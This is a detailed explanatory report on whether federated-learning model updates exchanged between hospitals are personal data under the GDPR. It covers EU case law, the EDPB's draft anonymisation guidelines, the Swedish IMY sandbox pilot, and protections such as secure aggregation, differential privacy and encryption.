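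The comparison is harder to carry out for a full round of training. Training software usually shuffles the records, which changes the final weights slightly even when the records stay the same. The hospital would have to train many times with the patient and many times without to separate the patient's effect from the effect of shuffling. (Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on the patient's effect.)

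### Can an update be anonymous for the hospital that sends it?

A hospital keeps its patients' names with their records, so it can identify any patient a model update relates to. The only open question is whether the update relates to a particular patient.

A hospital's keeping the patient records does not by itself make a model update personal data. A hospital that publishes the average age of its 3,000 patients still has their records, but nobody would normally call the average personal data. The EDPB accepts in its draft that an organisation can produce anonymous data without deleting the originals.

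A very strict reading would still make every update personal data for the hospital. The hospital knows all the records, so it could subtract the contributions of 2,999 patients from a gradient to find the contribution of the last. But it could do the same with the average age, so under this reading no statistic could ever be anonymous for the organisation that calculated it. The requirement that an inference be meaningful could avoid this result, because a hospital does not affect a patient's interests by calculating something already in its own database. This is an interpretation of the draft, and a regulator might not accept it.

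An update can probably be anonymous for the sending hospital in principle, but this would be hard to show. The with-and-without comparison has to support anonymity for every patient, including unusual ones such as a 98-year-old or someone who stayed four months. The hospital would also have to repeat the comparison when the model or the data changed. An update from one training step on a small batch of tabular records would often fail this test.

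For most projects, it would be simpler for the hospital to treat its updates as personal data. It would then need a legal basis for sending them and would have to tell patients who receives the updates. The extra work may be modest, because the hospital needs a legal basis for local training anyway.

### The same update in other hands

Under the draft, a cloud company that aggregates updates on the hospitals' instructions and has no purposes of its own is a processor, and whether the updates are personal data is assessed from the hospitals' point of view. If they are personal data for the hospitals, they are personal data for the company too, even if it could never identify a patient. The company then has a processor's duties, such as keeping the updates secure.

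Oddly, this gives the cloud company duties under the GDPR, while an independent institute that receives the same numbers, and may do what it likes with them, might have none. The Board reasons that controllers could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing. But its rule may be open to challenge. In *SRB*, the data protection supervisor argued that a full assessment of what Deloitte could do was unnecessary because Deloitte was not a controller and worked under contract. The CJEU did not rule on that argument, but it accepted that the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte.

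An independent aggregator could be a university that runs the server for its own research, though whether it is independent depends on who decides what. In a similar example in the draft, a hospital sends patient records without names to an independent research institute, and the draft judges from the institute's perspective whether they are personal data. That example assumes that the data never go back to the hospital, whereas in federated learning the aggregator sends a new model back to every hospital in every round.

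The university would first have to recover something about a patient from the update. The Board does not expect cost to stop the university. Most known re-identification techniques run on ordinary computers in a reasonable time, and the Board expects AI agents to make them even cheaper. An organisation that lacks the skill can hire someone who has it.

The university would then have to connect what it recovered to a person. A record of (68, 3, 1) could belong to dozens of patients. A record with thirty entries, including a rare diagnosis and an exact date of birth, probably belongs to only one, and the university might be able to match it with a news report or another dataset. In one of the Board's examples, a research institute relies on nobody with access to its table knowing whose records are in it. That would be harder to argue in many hospital projects, where the published protocol may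 reveal that the training data include every patient admitted with heart failure in certain years.

The university must also be able to tell whether a recovered record is correct. In another of the Board's examples, someone infers the salaries of a company's employees. One result is correct, but there is no way to know which, so the Board does not count the technique as effective. An aggregator that used Diana and colleagues' attack could not rely on this defence, because the attack includes a test that shows which recovered records are genuine.

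The Board advises against relying on a lack of motive, such as a claim by the university that it has no reason to attack its partners, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and because people can also identify someone by accident. It does allow an organisation to weigh the value of the re-identified data against the cost of getting them.

A contract that forbids the university from reconstructing records helps somewhat, but the Board does not treat it as a prohibition by law. The parties can change or ignore a contract, so it can only supplement technical measures. A ban in legislation carries more weight, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that people will break it.

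A low average success rate also does little to show that an update is anonymous. Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it. If one person is identifiable, the whole dataset counts as containing personal data unless the organisation handles that person's part separately. That seems hard to do with an update, because the unusual patient's contribution is mixed into the same weights as everyone else's.

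Other hospitals in the project normally receive only the average, but when only two hospitals take part, one can use the average to calculate what the other sent. In the earlier example, hospitals A and B sent weights of 0.40 and 0.80, which gave an average of 0.50. Hospital A holds three quarters of the records, so it knows that it contributed 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30. The remaining 0.20 came from hospital B, and dividing it by B's share of one quarter gives B's weight, 0.80. With three or more hospitals, A can calculate only the combined contribution of the others.

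Hospital A is also better able than a university to recognise B's patients, because it may have treated some of them. If A can identify a patient from what the aggregator sends it, then under *Scania* that information is indirectly personal data for the aggregator too, even if the aggregator could not have identified anyone.

The public does not ordinarily see individual updates, and the draft does not require an organisation to consider people who have no realistic way of getting the data. If a project published its updates, for example to let others check its results, it would have to consider everyone who might use them, including investigative journalists, unscrupulous companies and criminals. Poor security can also widen the group, because an organisation must consider hackers who are reasonably likely to get in.

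### How strong is the case on each side?

A lawyer arguing that updates are anonymous for an independent aggregator could start from *SRB*. Deloitte received people's comments word for word, and the Court accepted that these might not be personal data in Deloitte's hands. An aggregator receives only numbers calculated from many records. Even if it reconstructed a record, it would not have the patient's name. The German government in *Breyer* had legal means of obtaining the missing names, whereas a university acting as aggregator has no obvious right to demand a hospital's patient list. The lawyer could also cite Valadi and colleagues' mostly unsuccessful attacks on modern image models.

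The comparison with Deloitte is weaker than it looks, because a comment about the valuation of a bank may contain little that points to its author, while a detailed medical record may fit only one person in the country. The experimental evidence is also narrow, since a small difference in a network's design can determine whether reconstruction works. A hospital can therefore argue that a particular update is anonymous for a particular recipient, but not that updates are anonymous in general. Even an anonymous update may become personal data later as attacks improve, which is why the Board recommends rechecking anonymised data from time to time.

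A lawyer arguing that model updates are personal data would point out that the GDPR covers information in any form, including information encoded in parameters. Researchers have recovered exact records from updates, and membership inference requires even less information. The hospital can always put a name to a recovered record. The Swedish regulator's concern about a heart-failure project shows that authorities take this possibility seriously.

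This argument relies heavily on what is possible in a laboratory. The most complete reconstructions from an honest procedure used shallow, untrained networks and a single training step. The legal test is whether the risk in the actual project is insignificant, which does not require it to be zero. The argument also tends to omit the step from recovering a record to identifying the patient. The hospital could supply the name, but this matters for the aggregator only if the aggregator is reasonably likely to get it.

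The use of *Scania* is also open to criticism. Rossello (2024), in *C-319/22 Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel eV v Scania*, objects that the term "indirect personal data" appears in neither the GDPR nor earlier case law, and that the Court seems to have departed from the test it set in *Breyer*. But the Court relied on the same idea again in *SRB*, so an aggregator would be unwise to ignore it.

On current evidence, an aggregator that receives single-step updates from a simple network trained on small batches of detailed tabular records should treat them as personal data. If the project trains a large image model for many steps per round, with enough hospitals to prevent the subtraction described above, an independent aggregator can reasonably argue that the updates are anonymous for it. To support that argument, it would need attack tests on its own model that include the most unusual patients.

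### The attempt to rewrite the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus*. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws intended to reduce businesses' compliance costs. Under the proposed addition to the definition of personal data, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The information would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

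This would have made little difference to hospitals, which can identify their own patients, but it could have helped aggregators considerably. In the two-hospital project, the aggregator would no longer have had to worry that hospital A might recognise hospital B's patients, because a recipient's ability to identify people would not have made the data personal for the sender.

In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator for EU institutions, jointly urged lawmakers to reject the new definition. They argued that it went beyond the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. Civil society groups also objected. *Context Is Not a Loophole*, in the newsletter digidata, calls much of their response "politically understandable, but legally poor" and argues that if lawful anonymisation becomes too unattractive, organisations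 will keep processing personal data under messier arrangements. *Anonymisation After SRB*, in the same newsletter, welcomes the contextual approach in the Board's draft but considers the procedure too burdensome. Hospitals may well agree, because they would have to assess each recipient separately.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, left the new definition out of the negotiating position it announced on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, and The Brussels Times, in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), both report that the Council wants to keep the GDPR's existing definition and add a provision on *pseudonymisation*, which means replacing names with codes that only someone with separate information can trace back.

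The Council still has to agree on a text with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Until a new law takes effect, the existing definition of personal data, as the Court interpreted it in *Breyer*, *Scania* and *SRB*, applies to model updates.

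## What did regulators conclude about federated learning between hospitals?

In 2022 the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY), the national data protection regulator, examined how the law applied to one planned hospital project. It concluded in its final report, *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), that two care providers who exchange only model weights may still be disclosing patient data to each other. Regulators in Britain, in Spain and at EU level have taken a less definite position and leave those running each project to check for themselves.

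### The Swedish pilot

The two providers were Region Halland, a regional health authority, and Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported them. The providers wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. IMY made the project its first *regulatory sandbox*, an arrangement in which a regulator advises one project in depth and publishes its conclusions. About 15 people took part, mostly in workshops between September and December 2022.

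The design was ordinary, with two sites and an aggregator. The providers agreed on the model's structure and inputs, such as sex, age and length of stay. A record might describe a 68-year-old woman who stayed three days, and whether she was readmitted. The weights started at random values, and in every round each provider would train the model on its own records for an agreed number of passes. The providers set up the system as a pilot and used no real patient data in it.

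IMY and the participants agreed to examine three questions: whether each provider has a legal basis for training on its own records, whether exchanging weights discloses personal data to the other provider, and, if it does, whether the law allows the disclosure.

### Training on a provider's own patients

IMY answered the first question with a cautious yes. It considered a task in the public interest as the legal basis, together with the GDPR's exception for health data needed to provide health care. Both require support in national law. IMY looked for it in Sweden's Patient Data Act, which lets care providers use patient data to develop and assure the quality of their work.

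It was not obvious that training an AI model counts as quality work, because the official explanation of the related duty in Swedish health care law dates from the mid-1990s and mostly discusses incidents and irregularities in care. IMY reasoned that this explanation described quality work as people did it at the time, and that what counts as quality work can change with technology. Socialstyrelsen, the national board of health and welfare, favoured the same reading and told IMY that such a tool might well count if it could be expected to lead to better and safer care.

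This reading is sensible, but it is in tension with the GDPR's requirement that national law be clear and foreseeable from the patient's point of view. A patient who reads a provision about quality assurance may not expect it to cover training a predictive model, and a meaning that changes with technology is even harder to foresee. IMY wrote only that the Act's safeguards and the strong public interest may be enough to meet the requirement. Its conclusion also depends on the training being necessary, and IMY noted that courts assess necessity together with data minimisation, which the pilot did not examine.

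### How weights could disclose a patient

The second question was central to the project because the providers had chosen federated learning to avoid giving each other patient data. They told IMY that a local model might "remember" some of its training records. Its weights could then carry traces of those records into the combined model, which the other provider would receive.

The report describes two attacks that might bring the traces out. For either one, a provider needs the combined model and its own training records, and both providers would have these. The first attack is a form of membership inference:

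1. The attacking provider runs its own patients' records and some invented records through the combined model, and notes the predicted risks.
2. It uses these results to train a second model, called a *shadow model*, to tell whether a record was in the training data.
3. It applies the shadow model to other records that resemble those of its own patients.
4. It takes the records that the shadow model picks out and removes its own patients. The rest probably belong to the other provider.

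The attack works only if the two providers have broadly similar patients, for example in age and length of stay. A successful attack would reveal that a patient has heart failure.

The second attack is a form of model inversion. The provider starts with a random record and changes its values step by step until the model predicts a readmission risk close to 100%. According to the report, a record that scores this high was probably in the training data.

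Nobody carried out either attack. The providers estimated that an attacker would need intent, specialist knowledge of federated learning, and a couple of weeks' work, and even then might not succeed. IMY accepted that an attack would be cumbersome, but it treated the exchange of weights as a potential disclosure because an attack was possible.

IMY states this finding more strongly in its English summary than in the main text of its Swedish report. In the main text, IMY concludes that disclosure cannot be ruled out, but in the summary it writes that the providers "would be disclosing personal data". People who read only the summary are likely to think the finding is firmer than the analysis behind it.

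### Do the attacks work as described?

The model inversion attack has a serious flaw, which a small example makes clear. Suppose the combined model calculates

score = −6 + 0.05 × age + 0.1 × days in hospital

and converts the score into a probability in the standard way, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The 68-year-old who stayed three days has a score of −2.3, which is a risk of about 9%. A provider running the attack would keep raising the age and the length of stay. It might stop at a 95-year-old who stayed 60 days, with a score of 4.75 and a risk of 99%.

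The model would give this answer even if no such patient had ever existed, because it has learned that older patients with long stays tend to come back. A score near 1 may therefore describe only a typical high-risk patient. The attack also misses people like the 68-year-old, who could easily have been in the training data, because the search moves away from low-risk patients.

A high score would be better evidence if the model were more confident about its training records than about similar patients. This can happen when a model trains for too long on the same records. The providers planned to monitor and limit the number of training passes to prevent it.

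Membership inference has a sounder basis, but the version in IMY's report has a weakness too. The shadow model learns from real patients who were in the training data and invented patients who were not, so it may learn only to tell real patients from invented ones. If so, it will flag any plausible heart-failure patient as part of the training data, whether or not the other provider ever treated them. A fairer test would use real patients whom the provider had left out of training.

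The weights are still not safe. With only two sites, each provider may be able to work out the other's update in every round by subtracting its own from the combined result. IMY's report does not mention this. The European Union paper on federated learning warns that local models are more likely to reveal their training data early in training on one site's records.

The project's tabular records and random starting weights also made reconstruction easier, though its several passes over the data in each round made it harder. The providers could have learned a good deal by attacking their own trial system, without putting anyone at risk, because it held no real patient data.

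### The secrecy problem

If the weights disclose personal data, sending them needs its own legal basis. IMY thought the public-interest basis and the health-care exception could apply again, but Swedish law was the obstacle.

IMY read the Patient Data Act's provision on quality work as covering a provider's own operations. It doubted that the provision also covers Region Halland sending its weights, especially since the Act has a separate rule on disclosure. A possible argument for extending it is that Region Halland has to send the weights to improve its own care, because the model will not perform well enough without Sahlgrenska's patients.

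That separate rule allows disclosures that follow from other legislation. Both providers are public authorities, and Swedish authorities must give each other information on request unless it is secret. But patient data are generally secret, and an authority needs statutory support to disclose secret data. IMY did not assess whether any exception applied, so the third question remained open.

This was arguably a bigger problem for the project than the finding about weights. If the law had clearly allowed the two providers to share patient data for this purpose, they could have accepted that the weights might contain some and continued with suitable safeguards. Instead, they might have had no right to send the weights. The secrecy rules are specific to Sweden, so hospitals in another EU country would need to check their own law before drawing any lesson from this part of the pilot.

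IMY did not consider how the providers would meet the data minimisation principle or patients' right to information. It also left them to work out who would be the controller for the central server, and whether one provider could lawfully process data originating from the other. It limited its finding on disclosure to this design, and suggested that simpler models, less training or differential privacy might reduce the risk, but did not investigate any of them.

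Some of these questions were still open in Sweden two years later. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025) concerns a planned Health Data Bank that would send analyses to where the data are held. The proposed study would examine who the controller is in such a system and whether aggregated statistical results are anonymous.

### Would IMY reach the same conclusion today?

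IMY treated any training record that a provider could extract as personal data, even one such as "68, female, three days", which doesn't name the patient. It did not ask whether the provider could work out whose record it was. The CJEU's *SRB* judgment of 2025 and the EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines of 2026, both published after IMY's report, now make that question important.

This gap makes little difference for the provider that sends the weights, because it can match its training records to its patients. *SRB* therefore supports IMY's conclusion that sending the weights would need a legal basis.

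Whether the provider receiving the weights could identify patients depends on how detailed the extracted records are and what other information it has. Halland borders the region that includes Gothenburg, and some heart-failure patients have probably attended both providers, so one provider might recognise the other's patients from its own files.

The draft guidelines would weaken some of the providers' arguments. The EDPB advises against relying on an attacker's lack of motive, so the providers would gain little by arguing that an attack requires intent. The couple of weeks an attack takes is hardly a disproportionate effort either, and AI tools have probably shortened it since 2022. But the draft does not count an attack technique as effective if the attacker cannot tell correct results from false ones. Both attacks in IMY's report produce records that were only "probably" in the training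 data, and there is no good way to check those from the inversion attack.

The mere possibility of an attack is weak evidence that weights contain personal data. But the providers bear the burden of proof and had not run any attack tests, so they would still have trouble showing that the weights were anonymous. IMY would probably still tell them to treat the weights as personal data, though it would need to explain its reasons differently.

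### Regulators elsewhere

In their June 2025 paper, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Spanish regulator were more optimistic than IMY that attacks would be difficult. They said that nobody should assume updates are anonymous, but that reconstructing the original training data from them "in most cases may not be possible". They advised controllers to assess the risk when first designing the system, to examine the local models as well as the finished one, and to inform people about the risk of reconstruction. The Swedish providers raised the risk before any patient data were involved, but did not measure it.

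The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) puts more emphasis on the risks. In *Federated learning*, part of its guidance on privacy technologies, the ICO warns that local models can still contain personal information and that the information sites share may indirectly expose training data. The risk increases if an attacker can see one site's updates or watch the model change over time. In a two-hospital project, each hospital may be able to do both. The ICO therefore recommends combining federated learning with other protections.

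The ICO's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a guest post on a UK government blog, recommends a *motivated intruder test* at each stage of a project. The test is whether someone who wants to identify a person could do so with the means available. Because the test assumes intent, the Swedish providers could not have relied on the argument that an attacker would need it. The ICO's guidance applies to UK law, and the ICO is reviewing it because of changes made by the Data (Use and Access) Act.

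France's regulator, CNIL, has also advised Lille University Hospital and Inria, the French national institute for computer science. They wanted to use federated learning across several hospitals' *health data warehouses*, which are large databases of records kept for reuse. According to the trade publication ActuIA, CNIL selected the project and three others from 60 applications for enhanced support in its sandbox, but did not intend the sandbox to lift any GDPR requirements.

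CNIL's *Digital health and EdTech* (2023) announces the publication of the regulator's recommendations and names the Lille project, but takes no position on whether updates are personal data. In *AI System Security*, CNIL's innovation lab writes that federated learning may protect privacy better than a centralised system because it limits data transfers. The lab is comparing two ways of training, and updates could be much safer than a pooled database without being anonymous.

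In the University of Montpellier's *Toward Better Data Protection*, researcher Aurélien Bellet calls federated learning "part of the solution" but says that it is often not enough to guarantee confidentiality. Bellet works with the university hospitals in Lille, Caen, Amiens and Rouen, and his team collaborates with CNIL.

IMY, the ICO and the European and Spanish regulators agree that model updates can reveal personal data even when the records stay where they are, and that the risk depends on the project. They disagree somewhat about how serious the risk is, and none of them measured it on a hospital's model.

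### Guidance, fines and court cases

All of this is guidance, and courts may interpret the GDPR differently. IMY gave the Swedish providers advice rather than a formal decision, and explained that regulators do not intend to use their corrective powers when giving such advice in data protection sandboxes. The European Union paper carries a notice that it does not represent a policy position of the European Data Protection Supervisor. A hospital can still cite these documents to show that it took the risks seriously.

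Neither the regulators' papers nor the ICO's guidance cites an enforcement decision or court judgment on federated learning. The closest French cases involve health data that companies had collected centrally. In September 2024, CNIL fined Cegedim Santé €800,000. The company supplied software to doctors and collected patient data from a panel of them, and its clients used the data for studies. CNIL found that the data were pseudonymous, not anonymous, because re-identifying the patients was technically possible. According to CNIL's *Health data*, the regulator fined IQVIA Operations France €5 million in May 2026, partly for failing to respect guarantees meant to limit the risks to people whose data were in its health data warehouses.

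The Cegedim fine predates *SRB*, and a court might now require more than a technical possibility of re-identification. But the case shows how a federated project could break the law even if no one attacks the system. If hospitals wrongly assume that their updates are anonymous, they may send health data to each other for months without a legal basis.

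## Can added technical protections make an update anonymous?

Hospitals can use secure aggregation, homomorphic encryption or trusted hardware to restrict who can read an update. They can also use differential privacy, which changes the update so that it depends only slightly on any one patient. Only differential privacy can make the update itself anonymous, and it often makes the model less accurate.

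### Hiding updates in a sum

The aggregator needs only the total of the hospitals' updates. *Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic method that gives it that total without revealing the individual updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a version designed for phones. Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a *mask*, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel in the total.

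Suppose hospitals A, B and C have the values 12, 30 and 7 for one number in their updates. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 138 becomes 38 and −136 becomes 64. A and B agree on the mask 45, A and C on 81, and B and C on 62. In each pair, the first hospital adds the mask and the second subtracts it:

- A sends 12 + 45 + 81 = 138, which becomes 38.
- B sends 30 − 45 + 62 = 47.
- C sends 7 − 81 − 62 = −136, which becomes 64.

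The aggregator adds 38, 47 and 64 to get 149, which is 49 modulo 100. This is the true total, 12 + 30 + 7, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. The masks are equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so the aggregator can't learn anything about hospital A's 12 from the 38 it receives. For a weighted average, each hospital multiplies its update by its number of records before masking, and the aggregator divides the sum by the hospitals' combined number of records.

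If hospital C loses its connection before sending anything, its masks no longer cancel, and the aggregator gets 38 + 47 = 85 instead of 42. To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues have each participant beforehand split the secrets behind its masks into shares and give one to each of the others. If enough of the others cooperate, the aggregator can rebuild the uncancelled masks and remove them from the total.

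This creates a new risk. If C's message is only late, the aggregator will have both C's masked update and the masks needed to read it. To prevent this, each participant also adds a private mask, and the others help the aggregator recover either the shared masks or the private one, but never both. If the aggregator might lie about who dropped out, more than two thirds of the participants must cooperate. In a three-hospital project that means all three, so one missing hospital stops the round. Hospitals are usually online, so they can probably repeat the round with new masks.

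Secure aggregation adds little overhead for hospitals. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that, with 1,024 phones and about a million numbers per update, each phone would send 1.73 times as much data as without masks. Their formula gives only about 1.13 times as much for four hospitals. *DisAgg* (2026) describes the number of pairs of participants as a major burden in large federations, but five hospitals form only ten pairs.

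Legally, secure aggregation helps most with whether an independent aggregator receives personal data. A university running the server could argue that it has no realistic way to read any single hospital's update, so only the combined total needs to be assessed. Each hospital still has its own unmasked update, so secure aggregation doesn't change whether that update is personal data for the hospital.

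### What the sum still reveals

Secure aggregation does not protect two hospitals from each other, because the masks don't stop either one from subtracting its own update from the total. If only A and B take part, A can subtract its own 12 from the total of 42 to find B's 30. In the Swedish pilot, secure aggregation could have hidden each provider's updates from the server, but not from the other provider.

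In *Can the use of privacy-enhancing technologies enable federated learning*, a study responding to IMY's report, Brännvall, Linge and Östman (2023) note that adding participants blends the updates together. In the three-hospital example, A learns only that B and C contributed 37 between them. But if A and B share their values with each other, they can work out C's.

The total can also expose a patient's record without revealing which hospital it came from. If only one patient across the three hospitals activates a unit in the network, that unit's gradient in the total comes entirely from that patient. Dividing the unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient then recovers the patient's record, as it would with a single hospital's update.

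*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a similar limit in a federation of pharmaceutical companies. A participant can find out that one of the companies used a particular training sample, but can't tell which company if all of them take part in every round. That may be enough for a company protecting its trade secrets, but not for a patient whose presence in any of the hospitals' data reveals their diagnosis.

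### Limiting the effect of one patient

*Differential privacy* limits how much one person's record can change the result. Let M be the whole procedure that turns a hospital's records into an update, including any random noise. Let D be the records and D′ the same records with one removed. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible updates,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

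and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, including the record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection.

*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) explains the meaning of ε with a survey method from 1965. Each person asked a sensitive yes-or-no question flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and let the second coin decide the answer. Someone whose true answer is yes says yes 75% of the time, compared with 25% for someone whose true answer is no. The first probability is three times the second, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. No single response proves what that person's true answer is, but a researcher can still estimate the proportion of true yeses among a thousand people.

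In model training, the software usually *clips* each record's gradient, shrinking it if it exceeds a maximum size, and then adds noise in proportion to that maximum. Clipping alone isn't enough. The 68-year-old in the earlier readmission example had gradients of (13.6, 0.6, 0.2) for the weights and 0.2 for the bias. Clipping them to a total length of 1 gives roughly (0.999, 0.044, 0.015) and 0.015, and dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient still returns (68, 3, 1). If the hospital adds noise with a typical size of 1 to each number, the noise is much larger than the 0.015, and the division no longer returns the patient's values.

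Each round weakens the protection. If each of ten rounds has an ε of 0.5, the total ε is at most 5, though more careful accounting often gives a lower figure. Once the hospital has added the noise, nobody can weaken the guarantee by analysing the update further, unless they have other access to the records. Testing an update against known attacks doesn't provide this assurance about future ones.

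### The bound on membership inference

Differential privacy also limits how well anyone can tell whether a person's record was in the training data. *That which we call private* (2019) gives the bound as

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

The true positive rate is the proportion of people in the data whom the attacker identifies as being in it. The false positive rate is the proportion of people outside the data whom the attacker identifies as being in it.

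Suppose an attacker accepts a false positive rate of 1%, and δ is close to zero. With ε = 1, the attacker can identify at most 2.7% of the people in the data, and with ε = 3, at most 20%. At this false positive rate, the bound reaches 100% when ε is about 4.6, so ε = 8 sets no limit.

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) shows that differential privacy also caps an attacker's true positive rate, the share of people in the data whom the attacker correctly identifies as being in it. For ε = 8, the cap is 99.97%, which is hardly better than no cap.

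A large ε can still be useful. With ε = 8, an attacker who accepts only one false positive in 10,000 can correctly identify at most 30% of the patients whose records were used in training. The guarantee also covers an attacker who knows every record except one, and few real attackers know that much. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) argues that this helps explain why models with a large ε often resist attacks in practice. A hospital that chooses ε = 8 may therefore be protecting its patients well, but it would need attack tests to show this.

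### Protecting a record, a patient or a hospital

ε means little unless one knows what the hospital removed to get from D to D′. In a table of hospital stays, each row is usually one stay, and a heart-failure patient may have five. If ε is 1 per record, it can be as high as 5 for that patient. At a 1% false positive rate, the bound limits the attacker to 2.7% for a patient with one stay, but it exceeds 100% for the patient with five. Patients who are often readmitted, the people a readmission model is about, therefore get the weakest protection.

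The hospital can avoid this by clipping each patient's combined contribution instead of each row. Patients who attended two hospitals in the project still have weaker protection, because their data affect both hospitals' updates and the two values of ε add up.

Protection per site would hide whether a whole hospital took part. Such protection is practical with thousands of phones that each hold one person's data. With five hospitals, the noise would have to conceal about a fifth of the data, so the model would probably learn very little. Protection per patient is the most relevant kind because European privacy law protects patients rather than hospitals.

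The protection also depends on who adds the noise. If the aggregator adds noise after averaging, it has already seen the unprotected updates. If each of four hospitals adds enough noise to protect its own update, the noise in the total is twice as large as necessary. With secure aggregation, each hospital can add half as much, because the aggregator sees only the total.

Two hospitals can't safely split the noise this way, because each can subtract its own update and noise from the total. Each must therefore add enough noise to protect its patients without relying on the other's. Because the other hospital can't subtract that noise, differential privacy, unlike secure aggregation, could have protected each Swedish provider's patients from the other provider.

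### How this compares with the European draft

The EDPB's draft guidelines include a similar comparison, in which one removes all the data about a person and checks whether an inference about them still works the same way. Both approaches allow conclusions about the population as a whole.

The draft sets no numerical limit on how much the two results may differ. Differential privacy allows them to differ by a factor of up to e^ε, so a procedure with ε = 8 can satisfy the definition and still reveal a great deal. In a footnote on a related test, the EDPB says that data should count as relating to a person only if they produce a "significantly different" belief about that person, one that could affect a decision.

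That idea can be expressed in terms of ε. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that their neighbour is in a hospital's heart-failure data. If δ is zero, seeing the update can raise that estimate to at most 2.7% when ε is 1, and to at most 97% when ε is 8. The first change would rarely affect a decision about the neighbour, but the second easily could.

In other ways, differential privacy is stricter than the draft. It covers every inference, however trivial, and assumes an attacker with almost unlimited knowledge. The EDPB considers only inferences that could affect someone's rights or interests, and only the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. For example, the exact average age of 3,000 patients has no useful differential privacy guarantee because it contains no noise, but it would normally be anonymous under the draft. Likewise, an update without differential privacy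 may be anonymous.

The draft also removes everything about the person, whereas differential privacy often removes only one record. A mother's diagnosis, for example, may appear in her newborn's record as well as her own. A hospital that wants to use differential privacy as evidence of anonymity should therefore calculate ε per patient, over all rounds, and check whether other patients' records contain information about that person.

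### Calculating with encrypted updates

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with numbers it cannot read. The hospitals encrypt 12, 30 and 7, and the aggregator adds the encrypted values to get an encrypted 49 without learning any of these numbers. Ordinary encryption in transit protects an update only on its way to the aggregator, as Gorkhali and Shrestha note, because the aggregator has to decrypt it before averaging.

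Only someone with the decryption key can read an encrypted update. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (Sharma, Pajula and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, tested on Swedish health data, in which the sites decrypt the combined update and the aggregator has no key. This works well against an aggregator that tries to read the updates on its own. But if the sites share one key and the aggregator passes hospital B's encrypted update to hospital A, hospital A can read it.

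Brännvall and colleagues propose a design without a central aggregator. Four participants add the encrypted updates in pairs and then combine the two sums. The participant with the key receives only the final total, decrypts it and sends it to the others. The protection still depends on nobody passing an individual update to the participant with the key. The ICO describes another option, in which decryption is possible only after enough local models have been combined.

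Once the hospitals decrypt the combined model, it is the same as one trained without encryption, apart from small rounding errors. They can run membership inference on it, and in a two-hospital project each can subtract its own update to recover the other's. Brännvall and colleagues suggest that the hospitals could keep the finished model encrypted and have an outside company run it. Users could then query it but not inspect its weights, though this would take a lot of computing power.

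Encryption limits access to data but does not anonymise them. The EDPB accepts that encryption can support anonymisation by preventing people from reading the data. However, encryption is designed to be reversible, so an organisation must also consider whether anyone could decrypt the data without being given the key, for example by breaking the encryption. An independent aggregator without a key has a good argument that it cannot identify anyone from the updates. A cloud company acting as the hospitals' processor cannot use this argument. Encryption also helps the hospitals meet their duty to keep personal data secure.

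### Trusted hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is part of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the people who operate it. The hospitals encrypt their updates so that only the program inside can decrypt them. The program averages the updates and releases the result. Before sending anything, the hospitals can use *remote attestation*, in which the processor provides cryptographic evidence of which program it is running.

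With trusted hardware, each hospital's update is readable inside a processor outside the hospital, which doesn't happen with secure aggregation. The hospitals have to trust the manufacturer and rely on nobody breaking into the processor, and researchers have extracted secrets from such processors. The advantage is that the program can check individual updates for errors and add noise for differential privacy before anyone sees the average. If it doesn't add noise, the average reveals as much as it would with secure aggregation.

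Trusted hardware can support the argument that the aggregator's operator has no access to the updates, and it can be part of the hospitals' security measures. But Kollnig and Inverarity, in *Modern PETs and confidential computing*, a post for the Open Data Institute, warn that organisations cannot use such technology to escape their GDPR obligations. (*Confidential computing* is the usual commercial name for this approach.)

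### What the protections cost

Brännvall and colleagues tested differential privacy on two models. One predicted heart disease from 1,000 patient records, and the other classified skin conditions in about 10,000 images. The table gives the percentage of cases each model classified correctly.

| Model | No noise | ε = 30 | ε = 10 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (10 parameters) | 68.9% | 68.2% | 68.6% | 67.9% | 67.3% |
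| Skin images (3,591 trained parameters) | 64.7% | 45.1% | 41.5% | 35.6% | 19.2% |

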